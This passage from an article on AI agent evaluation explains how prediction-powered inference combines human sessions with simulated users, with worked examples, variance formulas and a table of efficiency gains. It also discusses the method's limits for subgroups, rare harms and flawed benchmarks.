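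estimate = *Ȳ*(*n*) + *λ*[*f̄*(*N*) − *f̄*(*n*)]

where

- *n* is the number of human sessions, and *Ȳ*(*n*) is the agent's average result in them, such as its success rate
- *f̄*(*n*) is the agent's average simulated result on the same *n* cases
- *f̄*(*N*) is its average simulated result on *N* further cases
- *λ* (lambda) is the weight given to the simulation, usually between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 60% of 200 sessions with human users. With simulated users, it succeeds in 72% of the same 200 cases and 68% of 5,000 others. The simulated success rate is 12 points too high on the 200 cases, but the lower rate on the other 5,000 indicates that the 200 were slightly easier than usual. With *λ* = 0.6, the corrected estimate is 60 + 0.6 × (68 − 72) = 57.6%.

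The simulator's 12-point error cancels out of this calculation because both simulated averages contain it and one is subtracted from the other. The method therefore doesn't require an accurate simulator. It uses the simulation only to adjust for how typical the human cases happened to be.

The method does require the *n* cases and the *N* cases to come from the same distribution of tasks and users, or the tester must reweight them using known characteristics of the population. The simulator must not have learned from either set. The cases should be independent, and both sets must be reasonably large. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) found that its formulas were noticeably less accurate with fewer than 20 human cases, and it leaves clustered data for future work. Agent tests often produce clustered data because one participant usually completes several tasks.

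The tester also has to decide which human and simulated sessions count as the same case. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) points out that a set of personas may resemble a population overall even when nobody can match each persona to a particular person. A tester can still match sessions by task, but that is looser than matching them by person.

### What the simulation adds

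The gain in precision depends on *ρ* (rho), the correlation between human and simulated results for the same case. If *N* is very large, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (*σ*² − 2*λρσs* + *λ*²*s*²) / *n*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the human results and *s* that of the simulated ones. The variance is smallest when *λ* = *ρσ*/*s*, which reduces it to *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²)/*n*. That is the variance of a purely human study with *n*/(1 − *ρ*²) sessions.

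Setting *λ* to 1 gives the simulated difference full weight. *PPI++* (2023), which introduced the adjustable weight, warns that this can produce a worse estimate than human data alone. If the simulator is poor, the difference between *f̄*(*N*) and *f̄*(*n*) is mostly noise, and *λ* = 1 adds all of it to the estimate. When human and simulated results vary equally, *λ* = 1 helps only if the correlation between them is above 0.5. The table shows how many human sessions would be needed without simulation to match the precision of 100 human sessions with it.

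| Correlation | Best *λ* | *λ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 63 |
| 0.35 | 114 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |

With *λ* = 0, the estimate doesn't use the simulated data. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) notes that every value of *λ* gives the same answer on average, so a bad choice makes the estimate less precise but not biased. But the tester has to estimate the best *λ* from the data, and a small human sample makes that estimate of *λ* unreliable too.

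Combining human data with simulated data has produced small gains so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues (2025) that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, which implies a correlation of about 0.35 between predicted and human decisions. Another team gained up to 14% on two social surveys. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they simulated, so adding such twins to a study of 100 people would be equivalent to having 104 people.

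Better simulators would help, but people's unpredictability limits how much. Suppose that people succeed in half of their conversations, and that success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Even a simulator that predicted the exact human success rate for every task would have a correlation of only 0.5 with the outcomes of individual sessions, because those rates don't show which person will fail. With that simulator, 100 human sessions would give as precise an estimate as 133 without it. To do better, a simulator would have to predict how particular people behave.

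Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher with enough human data to measure the simulator's error would be just as happy using the human data alone. With a gain of 14%, the researcher often would be. Simulated users may save more money earlier, by helping a developer choose which of many versions to test with people. Some of the versions chosen will be false leads. In a comparison Hullman and colleagues cite, based on 156 published experiments, simulations produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

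### Which claims a corrected test can support

A corrected test can support a claim about an average, such as an agent's success rate across a shop's usual customers. It can also support a comparison between two agents if people have used both. In the opening example, a developer with human sessions only for A would measure its 6-point error and might subtract it from both results. B would then still appear better, at 68% to A's 64%, although B's true rate is 60%. A new version of an agent therefore needs some human sessions of its own.

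Detecting small differences between agents takes large samples even with the correction. A purely human study needs about 2,300 independent sessions per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 64% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. A simulator with a correlation of 0.35 reduces this to about 2,000, and one with a correlation of 0.7 to about 1,200.

Claims about a subgroup need data from enough people in that subgroup, because a correction for the whole population can hide opposite errors. If the simulator adds ten points for one half of the customers and subtracts ten for the other, its average error is zero even though it is off by ten points for each half. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling simulated customers to be less polite brought their results closer to those of AAVE speakers, Indians and Kenyans but further from those of SAE speakers and Nigerians,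 though chance may explain some of this. Each group in that study had about 40 people and around 160 conversations, enough to estimate a success rate of 50% to within about 8 points either way. Adding simulated results that had a correlation of 0.35 with the human ones would narrow that only to about 7 points.

The method can't measure rare harms. In 300 human sessions, a harm that affects one person in 10,000 has a 3% chance of appearing. If it doesn't appear, the human average is zero, and the tester can't calculate a correlation or choose a weight. The simulation isn't a reliable substitute, because its users can vary too little to include most of the people at risk. Even tests on real conversations need large samples. OpenAI calculates that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of containing a failure only if the true rate is about 3 in 100,000 or higher. Williams and colleagues suggest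 sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the skew, which works only if the tester can identify those conversations in advance.

A correction measured in one population may also fail in another. Sessions with Americans don't reveal the simulator's error for Kenyans, and reweighting can't add a group that is missing from the sample. Yang's conditions for replacing human responses with a language model's exclude safety-critical uses and situations unlike anything in the training data.

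The corrected estimate can only be as good as the human results it is based on. If the participants were paid to play customers, the estimate describes paid role-players. If an automatic check decided whether each session succeeded, the check's errors remain in the estimate. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. The method also can't turn 20-minute sessions into evidence about dependence or learning a year later. To correct a simulated forecast of those effects, a tester would have to follow real users for a year.
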